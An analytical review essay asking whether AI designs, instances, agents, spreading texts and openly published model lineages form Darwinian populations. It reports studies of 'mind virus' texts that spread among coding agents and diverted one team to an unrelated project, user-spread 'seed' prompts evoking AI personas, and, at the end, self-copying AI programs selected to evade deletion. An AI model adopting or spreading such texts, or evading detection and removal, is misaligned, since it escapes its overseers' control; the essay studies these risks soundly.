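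In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) compared changes to AI designs with genetic mutations, using 935 ablations collected from 161 papers. An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or alter one part of a model and measure how its performance changes. Among the 568 ablations that removed a whole component, performance fell in 68%, stayed about the same in 19% and improved in 13%. Mutations show a broadly similar pattern of many harmful changes and few helpful ones, although only 1% to 6% were helpful in the organisms Spiro considered. After rescaling, the distribution of ablation effects was closest to the distributions of mutation effects in fruit flies and yeast.

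The evidence for this match is rather indirect. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms and generated artificial data from published summaries for the rest, including flies and yeast. The share of helpful changes also depends on how the experiments were found. It was zero among the 140 that Spiro gathered by hand and 15.3% among the 795 that a language model extracted from papers.

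Even an exact match would not show that the same process produced both distributions. Removing a part from almost any working machine is more likely to harm it than improve it, regardless of how people designed it. Spiro raises this objection using the example of a Boeing 737, and notes that deliberate errors in software have a similarly lopsided distribution of effects. Spiro concedes that modular design alone could explain the shape, but thinks evolution better explains it together with two other patterns. The number of named AI architectures has followed an S-shaped curve, and Spiro counts 14 features, including attention, that researchers invented independently several times each. Neither pattern adds much support for evolution, since sales of new products can also follow an S-shaped curve without selection. AI researchers also read one another's work, so the counts of independent inventions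 may be too high, as Spiro acknowledges.

A more basic problem is that ablations measure how a component affects performance, but selection depends on how often it is copied. Few developers may copy a component that raises test scores if it is hard to program.

### Running instances

Instances far outnumber models. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, roughly estimated that people started 15.8 billion conversations with one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, between April and early August 2025. A population this large may still contain no heritable variation.

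Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one model with the same instructions. They will write different things, because models usually choose their words partly at random and customers ask different questions. Some instances will please their customers more than others. But the company starts the next 1,000 instances from the same file, so they will behave much like the last 1,000. An instance's success makes no difference to the next generation, as when the clay determined how thick the village's pots would be.

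This changes once instances pass something on. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 save a useful note, and every later instance that starts with the note saves it again. If each instance with the note leads to 1.5 times as many successors as each one without it, the share with the note rises from 1% to about 37% in ten rounds. Selection is now acting on the notes, because the weights are still the same in every instance.

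### Agents with instructions and memory

An agent can pass on more than a bare model instance can. Its offspring is a new agent that starts with a copy of its instructions and memory, perhaps with edits. Agents vary in their instructions, tools and notes, and people may copy the ones that do their work well or cheaply. If an agent records a shortcut it found and its offspring receives the record, the offspring inherits an acquired characteristic.

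Whether agents form a Darwinian population depends on what people do with them. Someone who keeps one assistant for years and often revises its instructions has an agent that persists without reproducing, like the bakery with its changing morning routine. If several agents share a memory, descent is unclear because each reads what the others wrote. The owner can also replace the model but keep the files. If the new model responds differently to the same instructions, the agent may lose some of its traits even though its memory is intact.

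### Texts that models pass on

The notes in the example spread as exact copies, but language models often rewrite what they receive. Perez and colleagues measured how much of a text's character survives this. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, with six models and 20 starting texts that people had written. At each step, a fresh instance received the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers then compared properties of the final texts, such as reading difficulty, with those of the starting texts, and fitted the line

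final value = I + s × starting value.

The slope, s, is the share of a difference between starting texts that remains after 50 steps, so it measures heredity. Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, the intercept, I, is 9, and s is 0.25. A text that starts at 8 years ends at 11, and one that starts at 20 ends at 14, so a difference of 12 years shrinks to 3. If the chains continued, both texts would approach the attractor, I/(1 − s), which is 12 years. Perez and colleagues define an attractor's strength as 1 − s, which is 0.75 here. At a strength of 1, the final text's difficulty would not depend on the starting text's, so there would be no heredity over the length of the chain.

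Every combination of model, instruction and property tested had an attractor. Attraction was weakest when the models were asked to rephrase the text and strongest when they were asked to continue it. Toxic language soon disappeared whatever the starting text, while differences in length lasted longer. Fine-tuning moved some of the attractors, making the final texts shorter and harder to read. In two of the models, the texts settled around two levels of positivity instead of one. Heredity could survive in those two models if cheerful texts stayed cheerful and gloomy ones stayed gloomy, but the two clusters alone do not show that they did.

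Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model. They passed an invented news article containing 26 facts through 100 steps, and repeated this 100 times. Each instance's only task was to share the important parts with the next. On average, 8.8 facts survived. Most losses came in the first 20 steps, and the texts changed little after that. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. In another experiment, texts that began with different degrees of certainty all ended up moderately confident. The instances had identical weights and no memory of earlier steps, so only the text could carry differences down the chain.

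Neither experiment includes selection, and neither did the chains of people who passed on rhythms. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) added selection in *Mind Viruses*, a study of ideas and goals that spread among agents because the agents that adopt them pass them on. A language model repeatedly altered a set of texts, and the researchers scored the new versions by how well they spread and used the scores to guide the next round. These texts meet Lewontin's conditions, although the researchers controlled which ones reproduced, as a breeder does.

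The researchers then tried the texts on teams of six coding agents. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Some texts spread, and one team assigned to write software started a whale conservation project instead. Harmless ideas generally spread better than harmful ones, more capable models tended to be more resistant, and a short warning in an agent's instructions prevented almost all spread. Texts developed in teams where the first agent could message everyone did poorly when the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to persuade the others. A text's success therefore depended on the network as well as on its wording, which makes that success less intrinsic in Godfrey-Smith's sense.

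### Personas that users spread

Lopez documents a related phenomenon outside the laboratory, drawing on hundreds of Reddit accounts or more. In spring 2025, many users began to report that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a character with mystical interests, especially in spirals. They posted short prompts, called seeds, to evoke similar personas in other people's chats, and longer files, called spores, to preserve a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds and found that about half worked, even on a newer model. Some users moved their persona to another company's model, and some published manifestos hoping future models would train on them. Activity fell in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, although the company brought the model back within days.

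The offspring in these cases could be a copy of the text or a new appearance of the character. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, argues that the pattern of information is what reproduces and that the persona is more like a symptom. In Hull's terms, the text would be the replicator and the persona the interactor, because people share a seed for the character it evokes. Seeds vary in wording, and a user who pastes one copies it exactly.

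But similar personas need not have a common ancestor. Lopez thinks that the main themes arose independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find that other people had insights they had thought were their own. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that consciousness, persistence and resonance recurred in texts promoting quite different ideas. If a model tends to produce such a character whenever a conversation turns mystical, the personas resemble one another for the same reason that Sperber's stars do. Many of them may be alike because GPT-4o's weights produced them all, not because one was copied from another, and Lopez suspects that an update to that model in late March 2025 set off the boom. A persona has a clearer parent when a user evoked it with someone else's seed. Lopez did not count how many copies different seeds left, so these cases are better evidence of copying than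 of selection.

A persona can also be passed on through training. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) concerns Sydney, a character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023 and that people then wrote about widely. The researchers evoked a Sydney in 12 models, most of them trained after those texts spread, with only the instruction "You are Sydney". The line of descent runs from texts to weights and back to texts, a little like a fern's, which alternates between two kinds of plant. But the copy may be poor, because the models learned from what people wrote about Sydney as well as from Sydney's own words.

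*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection among such texts is strong, variants will come to differ according to how they spread. A persona that depends on a long private relationship does better if its user stays well, while a text that only needs someone to post it can succeed even if it harms that person. The post proposes checking in late 2026, and says that if the personas still look much alike, this will be evidence against strong selection. It also notes that people can mix these texts freely and that companies replace models within months, so a lineage may not last long enough to adapt.

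One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objects that this approach leaves out what users believe, comparing it to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Users may spread a persona because they believe that a conscious being needs their help. Another commenter replies that a text may spread better if it is presented as coming from a conscious being, whether or not it does. These points are compatible. Users' beliefs can explain why a text spreads, but its spread is not evidence that the beliefs are correct.

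Whether something is a Darwinian individual does not determine whether it is an agent or has moral status. A virus can be a Darwinian individual without having plans, and a person with no children still has plans and matters morally. Lopez estimated the number of conversations at 15.8 billion to argue that even a 0.01% chance of personhood in each could be morally equivalent to more than a million people. That argument may be wrong, but the lack of heritable variation among the instances does not refute it. A seed prompt also would not become an agent or deserve protection just because selection had shaped its wording.

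### When a tool becomes part of an individual

Rainey asks when an AI system might become part of a larger individual that also includes a person. He answers that the combination itself must vary, reproduce and pass on its differences. Dependence is not enough, so someone who cannot work without a chatbot is still only using a tool if the two do not reproduce as a unit.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs to their children's devices. The devices cannot reproduce by themselves, but the law would make people do it for them. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, selection would act on the combination. Rainey expects that people and devices would come to depend more on each other, until the law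 was no longer needed.

He uses an experiment on bacteria to illustrate how an outside rule can create such a unit. Researchers put equal numbers of a red and a green strain into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used each one to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the green strain took over because it grew faster. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains were still present after 35 rounds. The rule for choosing wells kept the strains together, since they had no tendency to cooperate at the start.

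For people and AI, heredity would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Companies often replace models within months or a few years, while a human generation takes decades. A child might inherit a parent's saved conversations and settings but use them with the same new weights as everyone else. People would also copy settings from their friends. Rainey makes a related point about the microbes in the human body, which would form a unit of selection with their host if babies received them only from their mothers and none moved between people afterwards.

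Rainey considers the objection that his argument would apply equally to hammers. He grants that the cases are strikingly similar, but thinks AI differs because it can learn from its user and respond at once, so the two could adapt to each other quickly. This is a reason to expect faster change, but being a Darwinian individual doesn't require it. A law that made parents copy their hammers for their children would also create a population of person-hammer pairs, though the hammers would probably have little effect on how many children people had.

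In his 2026 paper, Rainey describes two other possibilities. AI systems might remain shared infrastructure that affects which people do well but doesn't create lineages of people and AI together. Or they might begin to reproduce and evolve on their own and then form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with other cells. He warns that people might not stay in control of such a partnership just because they built the AI. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and now depend on the cell's nucleus.

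Firms may be a more likely setting than families, because they can open new branches without waiting for children to grow up. Rainey suggests that a firm might put its routines, training and decision-making methods into an AI system, which its owners could copy to a new place and use to recruit and train staff. The new firm could resemble its parent more closely than an ordinary spin-off does, because less would depend on what its founders remembered or disliked. Competition might then favour firms whose staff fitted the system's routines. Rainey calls his analysis speculative. The process could also fail if most firms rent their AI from the same few companies, because each update could make the firms more alike and remove the differences that selection acts on.

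## Do openly published AI models form a Darwinian population?

Published weights are easier to study than any other part of an AI system that might have offspring. Developers upload them to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models, and some say which existing model they started from. Companies' private models may also have long lines of descent, but outsiders cannot trace them.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed the site's records of 1.86 million models. A record can include a tag identifying the model's parent and how the uploader produced the new model from it. The uploader may have fine-tuned the parent, merged it with other models, quantised it (stored its weights less precisely to save memory), or added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the parent behaves. One language model from IBM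 had 146 recorded descendants. Of its 18 children, 13 were quantised copies and five were fine-tuned models, and only two of the fine-tuned models had children of their own.

These tags are voluntary. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site have a listed parent, so the recorded families are incomplete.

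### Labels as a genome

Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by treating a model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata are the short labels on a model's record, such as its licence, languages and task (for example, translating text or classifying images). The researchers represented each model as a list of numbers by counting how often each term appeared in its metadata and giving rare terms more weight than common ones. The similarity of two models was the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if their metadata contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. Other measures gave the same general pattern, as did comparisons of model cards, the longer descriptions that accompany about two-thirds of the models.

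The comparison with DNA is loose because metadata only describe a model, whereas genes help to build an organism. An uploader can change the licence label without changing the weights, and two models with identical labels may produce very different outputs. Comparing metadata is therefore a rather indirect way to study heredity in models.

Models in the same family had much more similar metadata than models picked at random, but children often differed from their parents. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 recorded inheritances, and the task changed in about 23%. Most changes followed a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences to fit the changes as closely as possible, and 84% of changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. For tasks the figure was 95%. Choosing the best-fitting order guarantees some agreement, but these figures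 are too high for that alone to explain them.

Descendant models tended to have more permissive licences than their parents. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, yet uploaders who replaced it most often chose the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Descendants also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English, and their model cards were about half as long.

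Laufer and colleagues suggest that models are evolving in response to environmental pressures, such as demand for open licences. This may be true, but changes between parent and child belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. These changes are guided variation or, in some cases, careless labelling, and they could make permissive licences more common even if every model had the same number of children.

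### Why siblings look more alike than parent and child

In the study, siblings, meaning two models fine-tuned from the same parent, had more similar metadata than a parent and its child. We would expect the opposite if children changed rarely and at random, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction.

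A short calculation, which does not appear in their paper, indicates how frequent the changes would have to be. Suppose a trait has two states, such as a restrictive or a permissive licence, and each child independently changes state with probability m. Parent and child agree with probability 1 − m. Siblings agree if neither changed or if both did, which has probability

(1 − m)² + m².

This exceeds 1 − m by m(2m − 1), so siblings are more alike only if m is greater than one half.

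| Chance that a child changes (m) | Parent and child agree | Siblings agree |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | 74.5% |
| 23% | 77% | 64.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% |

A consistent direction of change is therefore not enough to make siblings more alike than parent and child. If a trait has only two states, all the children of one parent that change do so in the same direction, yet siblings are still less alike than parent and child unless more than half of the children change. With more than two states, siblings agree even less often, because two that both change may end up different. The measured rates of change for licences and tasks are far below one half, so either other parts of the metadata change much more often, or the children do not change independently and at the same rate in every family.

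The second possibility is likely, because uploaders share tools. Fine-tuning software often fills in labels and writes the model card, and about 30% of derived models have a card with a phrase like "automatically generated". Two siblings uploaded with the same software can share labels that neither got from the parent. Suppose there are five families of equal size. If every child in one family switches to the same new licence and no other child changes, parent and child agree 80% of the time, but siblings always agree.

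The tag that names the parent may also make siblings look more alike, regardless of what they inherited, because both siblings have it and their parent does not. This would not apply if the researchers left the tag out of the comparison.

Very large families could also produce the result. A model with 500 children belongs to 500 parent–child pairs, but its children form 124,750 sibling pairs. The dataset has 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 119.8 million sibling pairs, or roughly 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model. The sibling average therefore mostly reflects a few enormous families, while smaller families have more influence on the parent–child average. If those enormous families happen to be unusually uniform, siblings will look more alike on average than parents and children do, even if this isn't true in most families.

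Sibling models often differ more from each other in their weights than from their parent. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) fine-tuned an image model three times with identical settings but different random seeds, and the siblings were further from one another than from their parent. This is usually the case because two children that each move a distance d from the parent in unrelated directions end up about 1.41d apart. They are closer to each other than to the parent only if the angle between their directions is less than 60 degrees. Horwitz and colleagues note in their later paper that this sometimes happens, for example when a developer trains many versions of one model with slightly different settings.

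### Merging

Models can also have more than one parent. In the simplest kind of merging, a developer averages two models with the same design, weight by weight. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it will be 0.4 in the merged model. This is blending inheritance. If developers merged random pairs in every generation, the variance in each weight would halve each time, as Fisher calculated for living things.

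Averaging the weights of models makes most sense when the models are closely related. A model's internal units can change places without affecting what the model does, so weights in the same position in two unrelated models may serve different functions. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps its parent's arrangement, so the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually correspond. Models trained separately from random weights are in this respect like different species, even if they have the same design.

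Averaging models' weights does not necessarily average their abilities. Horwitz and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues improved accuracy by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models. If abilities averaged too, a merged model could never do better than its best parent. Jenkin's argument that a rare advantage halves with each mating therefore need not apply to the abilities of merged models.

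Laufer and colleagues found that merging is much rarer than the other ways of deriving a model, and they left merged models out of their similarity measurements. Horwitz and colleagues report that merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. They also found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants. As they acknowledge, this does not show that merging makes a model more successful. Developers may prefer to merge models that are already good or popular.

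### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. For example, the developer might put thousands of questions to a large model and train a smaller one to give the same answers. The student can learn to behave much like the teacher without receiving any of the teacher's weights.

If the student model began as a member of a different family from the teacher, distillation is a form of horizontal transmission. The student has the weights of one lineage, modified by training, and some of the behaviour of another, much as a cornet might have a valve copied from a rival maker. If the student began from random weights, the teacher may be the only earlier model that shaped it, and could reasonably count as its parent.

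Weights and behaviour can therefore have different family trees. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) developed a score that uses only the weights of two models to assess whether they share ancestry. On benchmarks of small models, it completely separated descendants, including fine-tuned and quantised ones, from distilled models and models trained independently. In a small test on public models from the LLaMA-2 family, it correctly identified three as related and seven as unrelated. A distilled student would be missing from a family tree based on this score, even if it had learned nearly everything from its teacher.

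### Recovering family trees from weights

Since most models are published without a named parent, researchers have tried to work out descent from the weights. The 2024 method of Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen uses two clues. The first is the distance between two models' weights, since fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. On a test tree of 21 models, this distance corresponded almost perfectly to the number of steps between the models. The second clue is the number of extreme weights, which tends to rise while a model learns general abilities and fall while it specialises. Of two closely related fine-tuned models, the one with more extreme weights is therefore probably the parent.

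The researchers tested the method on four collections of 105 image models, most of which they had fine-tuned themselves. The method found between 83% and 100% of the links between parent and child models, including which model was the parent. On a deeper tree of 121 models, it found 79%.

The method did much worse on three real families from Hugging Face, where it recovered 33%, 19% and 51% of the links. Horwitz and colleagues raised these figures to 79%, 80% and 85%, largely by using the site's records as well as the model weights. They drew on upload dates, since a parent nearly always appears before its child, and kept any parents that uploaders had recorded, as uploaders often do for merged models. They also assumed that quantised copies have no children.

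Many commercial models are available only as a service, so outsiders can't examine their weights. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) inferred parentage using only the probabilities that a model assigns to chosen texts. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it was trained on, and the researchers expected models later fine-tuned from it to keep part of this increase. A candidate is probably a model's parent if the model assigns high probabilities to the examples used to train the candidate and also to one further set of examples.

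The researchers built 25 small family trees, each with seven or nine models, to test two methods of identifying a model's parent. With the original training examples, the methods found the right parent for 84% and 74% of models. With similar examples not used in training, they found it for 50% and 56%, compared with about 17% for random guesses in a tree of seven. The researchers also tried measuring distances between models' weights, which found every link in these trees but not which model in each pair was the parent.

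These tests are easier than the real problem. Ogawa and colleagues assume that no model in the family is missing and that the investigator knows which tasks the developers might have used for training. None of the methods can yet reliably recover descent through both merging and distillation. Still, the tests show that fine-tuned models carry lasting traces of their ancestry, as the manuscripts of *The Canterbury Tales* do.

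### Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction

Open models clearly vary, but the number of uploads overstates the variation, because many are exact duplicates of popular models and many others are quantised copies with almost the same weights as the originals.

There is good evidence of heredity, including in what models can do. Horwitz and colleagues examined a family of 17,500 models related to the language model Mistral-7B. About 300 had scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They estimated each of these models' scores by averaging the scores of the five nearest models in the family network. The estimates were wrong by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored family relationships. Close relatives may also resemble each other because similar developers trained them on similar data, so inheritance may not explain all of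 the improvement.

Reproduction is extremely unequal. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tuned offspring of 4,121 base models. 52 of the base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of the offspring.

Openly published models therefore seem to meet almost all of Lewontin's conditions. They must still meet Godfrey-Smith's causal requirement, that models have more or fewer offspring because of differences that the offspring inherit. Unequal numbers of offspring are not enough to establish this, because random copying produces them too, and a few very large families could arise if developers copied whichever model others were already using.

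### How close open models come to a paradigm case

Fidelity is high among open models. A computer can copy a file of weights exactly, and a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its parent. Variation is also abundant, since developers can use each new dataset or training method to modify a model in another way.

Competition among base models is harder to judge. A developer with one project and a limited budget will often choose a single base model and pass over the others. But downloading a file does not use it up, and a developer who likes two models can fine-tune both or merge them. Base models compete for developers' time and computing budgets more than jokes compete for listeners, but probably less than dining tables compete for space in a house.

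The fitness landscape appears smooth in some directions and very steep in others. The TruthfulQA result suggests that small changes in weights usually have modest effects on performance. Quantising also changes the weights only slightly, yet 99.41% of quantised models have no recorded children. Horwitz and colleagues attribute this to developers preferring to fine-tune or merge the more accurate original. Quantised copies can still be very popular with people who only want to run them, so downloads are a poor measure of how many offspring a model has.

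Success also depends partly on things outside the weights. Bhandari and colleagues found that patterns of adoption differed between companies' models, and suggest that company strategy matters as well as a model's own qualities. Laufer and colleagues report that models with a DOI, a permanent identifier often used for academic papers, had 29 times as many downloads as models without one. A DOI may attract downloads by making a model look trustworthy, but uploaders may also be more likely to request one for a model that is already popular.

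Godfrey-Smith's three parameters for collectives, which include a single-cell bottleneck, hardly apply to AI models, because a model's weights do not reproduce separately and then combine into a new model.

A population also needs time to accumulate improvements, and many lineages of open models are short. Over 96% of the vision models that Horwitz and colleagues examined were one step from the original base model. Among language models, 55% were one step away and just over 5% were five or more. Laufer and colleagues found a few lineages that reach nearly 40 generations. But if most developers start again from a new base model whenever a better one appears, few fine-tuning improvements will build on one another within a single line of weights.

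### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how far inherited features affect a model's number of descendants. The closest is Bhandari and colleagues' estimate of each base model's "relative fitness", λ. They adapted an equation for the growth of citations to scientific papers, in which the number of fine-tuned offspring rises over time and levels off at

e^λ − 1.

A model with a λ of 3 would end up with about 19 offspring, and one with a λ of 5 with about 147. The researchers calculated λ by fitting this curve to the number of offspring a model already had. High fitness therefore cannot explain why a model had many offspring, because fitness here only describes how many it had or is expected to have. For some models the fit also gave a λ of 100,000 or more, which implies an impossible number of offspring.

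The figures for quantised copies link quantisation to reproduction, and the link has a plausible explanation. But quantised copies keep appearing because people make them from full-precision models, not because they inherit the feature from quantised parents. Sterile worker ants are similar, since their numbers depend on how many the queen produces. The pattern does not show that selection is changing the abilities of open models.

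To measure selection, researchers would need to record the features of base models at the time developers chose between them, then count each model's descendants and check whether they kept those features. They would also have to separate the effects of a model's abilities from those of its maker's reputation, its licence, its release date and the number of people already using it. A company could help by releasing two similar versions that differ in one inherited ability, on the same day, with equal publicity and the same terms. If one version then had more fine-tuned offspring, and they kept that ability, this would be direct evidence of selection. Even the counts would need care because parentage is self-reported, and some tools record a model's parent automatically while some uploaders never mention it.

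Open models probably form a Darwinian population in the minimal sense, because developers presumably choose which models to fine-tune at least partly by how well they work. The evidence for descent is strong, but the evidence for selection is still mostly this inference. Open models copy their inherited material more faithfully than most cultural variants do, but their short lineages and the influence of companies keep them well short of a paradigm case.

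## Does human control make the evolution of AI less Darwinian?

Developers choose which models to fine-tune, but human selection alone does not rule out a Darwinian process, since potters also choose which pots to copy. AI developers do have far more control than potters, because they can test a model before anyone uses it, retrain it if they dislike its behaviour, and delete every copy they hold.

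### Hendrycks's claim

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks this control makes little difference. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They have what he calls retention because developers build new systems by copying or modifying old ones. They also differ in fitness because people are more likely to adopt and imitate systems that are accurate, cheap and adaptable.

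His retention condition is very easy to meet, because it only requires earlier AI systems to influence later ones in some way. Even a model trained from scratch counts if its developers reuse a successful design or dataset. Selection also requires some models to have more offspring than others. If every laboratory learned equally from all of last year's models, this year's models would resemble last year's, but there would be no selection among them.

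Following Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions for selection in an appendix. A trait must vary, and individuals with more of it must leave more information behind, partly because of the trait. The variation must also persist "without developmental bias". This last condition excludes cases like the wealth example, where a bias in inheritance cancelled the effect of selection. AI developers deliberately introduce such a bias whenever they try to make each model better than the last, so AI development often fails the strict version. Hendrycks calls these conditions sufficient, not necessary, so selection may still be at work, but someone has to measure how much it contributes.

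He also drops the distinction between natural and artificial selection. In his view, people often have little real freedom in choosing between AI systems, because a company that picks a less competitive system may lose to one that doesn't. If so, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He predicts that this process will favour selfish AI systems, but his critics dispute that.

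The point about competition is a good one, but it concerns selection among companies' ways of choosing models, which are a different population. Suppose five companies release whatever model scores highest on a test, and five others also spend six months checking each model for errors. If customers prefer speed, the careful companies may shrink or close. Careful checking could then become rare without anyone deciding that it should, even though people chose every release deliberately. This would be more than a difference in survival or growth only if new companies copied the methods of successful ones. If the careful companies give up checking under pressure, most of the change is guided variation.

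### Dogs, cats and language models

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them a marginal case. One of their reasons is horizontal transmission. Companies borrow one another's improvements so freely that lines of descent become tangled, which makes selection less effective.

This objection applies better to design techniques, which do move freely between companies, than to openly published weights, which developers rarely merge.

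Boudry and Friederich also expect AI to advance by large, designed leaps. In a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, a population moves gradually across a fitness landscape through small variations. AI developers can instead replace a whole system with one designed from scratch. Their view seems right for companies' main models when developers train them from new random weights.

Boudry and Friederich attach most importance to foresight, which affects both which variants people make and which ones they keep. They think the choice of what to keep matters more. If people choose what to keep, even random changes can lead to results they want.

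They compare this with the domestication of animals. Biologists most often distinguish domesticated animals from others by who controls their reproduction. Dog breeders decide which dogs mate, so pedigree dogs are domesticated. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. An animal that escapes and breeds without human control has gone feral.

By the same test, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and discard. As Boudry and Friederich point out, a model like GPT-4 does not produce its successor by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could breed them to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

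Domestication is an odd example of a less Darwinian process, though. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders because their results showed how much selection could do. He then moved from deliberate breeding to "unconscious selection", in which people keep their favourite animals without planning to change the breed, and then to selection in nature. Boudry and Friederich agree that human intentions make no difference to whether selection occurs. They think the distinction matters for predicting which traits will spread, but they regard whether to call breeding "natural selection" as a merely verbal question.

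They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, but whether people direct the process is not one of his eight parameters. They take that dimension mainly from Dennett, who in 2017 described human culture as "de-Darwinizing" as people come to understand and plan more of it. On Godfrey-Smith's parameters, human control can make a population more or less Darwinian. A breeder who insists on a single design removes variation. But a breeder who gives every candidate the same test makes success depend on the candidate's intrinsic features. On that parameter, the breeder's population is closer to a paradigm case than one in an open market, where success may depend on advertising or a company's reputation.

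### Breeding and retraining

The comparison with domestication also leaves out direct changes to a model, one of the main ways that people control AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that when language models behave badly, laboratories retrain them and select against the behaviour in later releases, which he calls domestication "working as advertised". But a breeder who wants less barking lets the quieter dogs mate, since puppies do not inherit their parents' training. Developers, by contrast, can retrain a model whose answers they dislike, and versions later fine-tuned from it will usually inherit the change.

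The Price equation represents these two kinds of control with separate terms. Suppose a company has complete control over four versions of a model, which score 60, 62, 64 and 66 on a test, an average of 63. If it makes exact copies of the best version and discards the others, the average rises to 66 entirely through selection. If it instead keeps all four and retrains each to score 3 points higher, the average also rises to 66, but without any selection.

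Human control makes AI development less Darwinian when people alter models directly, because selection then explains less of how the models change. Choosing between models is still selection, however carefully people do it. Developers do both, and the balance probably differs between companies.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", their term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, describes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and people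 lose control.

Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, is a small example of ecosystem evolution. Ray filled part of a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the only selective pressure was for rapid self-copying, and the programs became shorter because shorter ones took less time to copy. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that parasites then appeared, which needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of those parasites. Ray had not set any of this as a goal, though he had designed the environment in which it happened.

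Reproduction outside human control does not guarantee evolution. The computer viruses of the 1980s spread from machine to machine by themselves, but they did not evolve, because their copies did not vary. Who controls reproduction and whether selection occurs are thus separate questions:

| Population | What controls reproduction | Selection on inherited differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | Breeders | Yes |
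| Instances of one AI model with the same instructions | The company that runs it | No |
| Programs in Tierra | The programs themselves | Yes |
| Computer viruses of the 1980s | The viruses themselves | No |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring because it assumes central control, an objection Boudry quotes. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

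Boudry replies that breeding is still breeding when many people do it. Medieval crops and dog breeds also came from the separate and often unconscious choices of thousands of people. He is right that this is not blind selection. But thousands of people can each control a few models without anyone controlling the population. Nobody decides which families of models will grow on Hugging Face, because each developer chooses only what to fine-tune. Openly published models therefore lie somewhere between the two scenarios, a little like house cats.

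Another objection is that breeders usually select for traits that don't affect their control. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in. People select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the paper. Boudry answers that chess programs have long been far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs do only one thing, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write and run software. However, this argument is about whether people will keep control of reproduction, and selection can be acting now whether or not they do.

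### When control creates selection

Attempts at control can cause selection. Bacteria evolve resistance because people use antibiotics, and Müller and his colleagues expect something similar if people try to eliminate AI systems that copy themselves. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 copies of such a program are hard to detect. In each round, people delete 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones, and all the survivors copy themselves at the same rate. Over four rounds, the hard-to-detect share rises from 1% to about 5%, 20%, 56% and then 86%. It would have stayed at 1% if people had deleted nothing.

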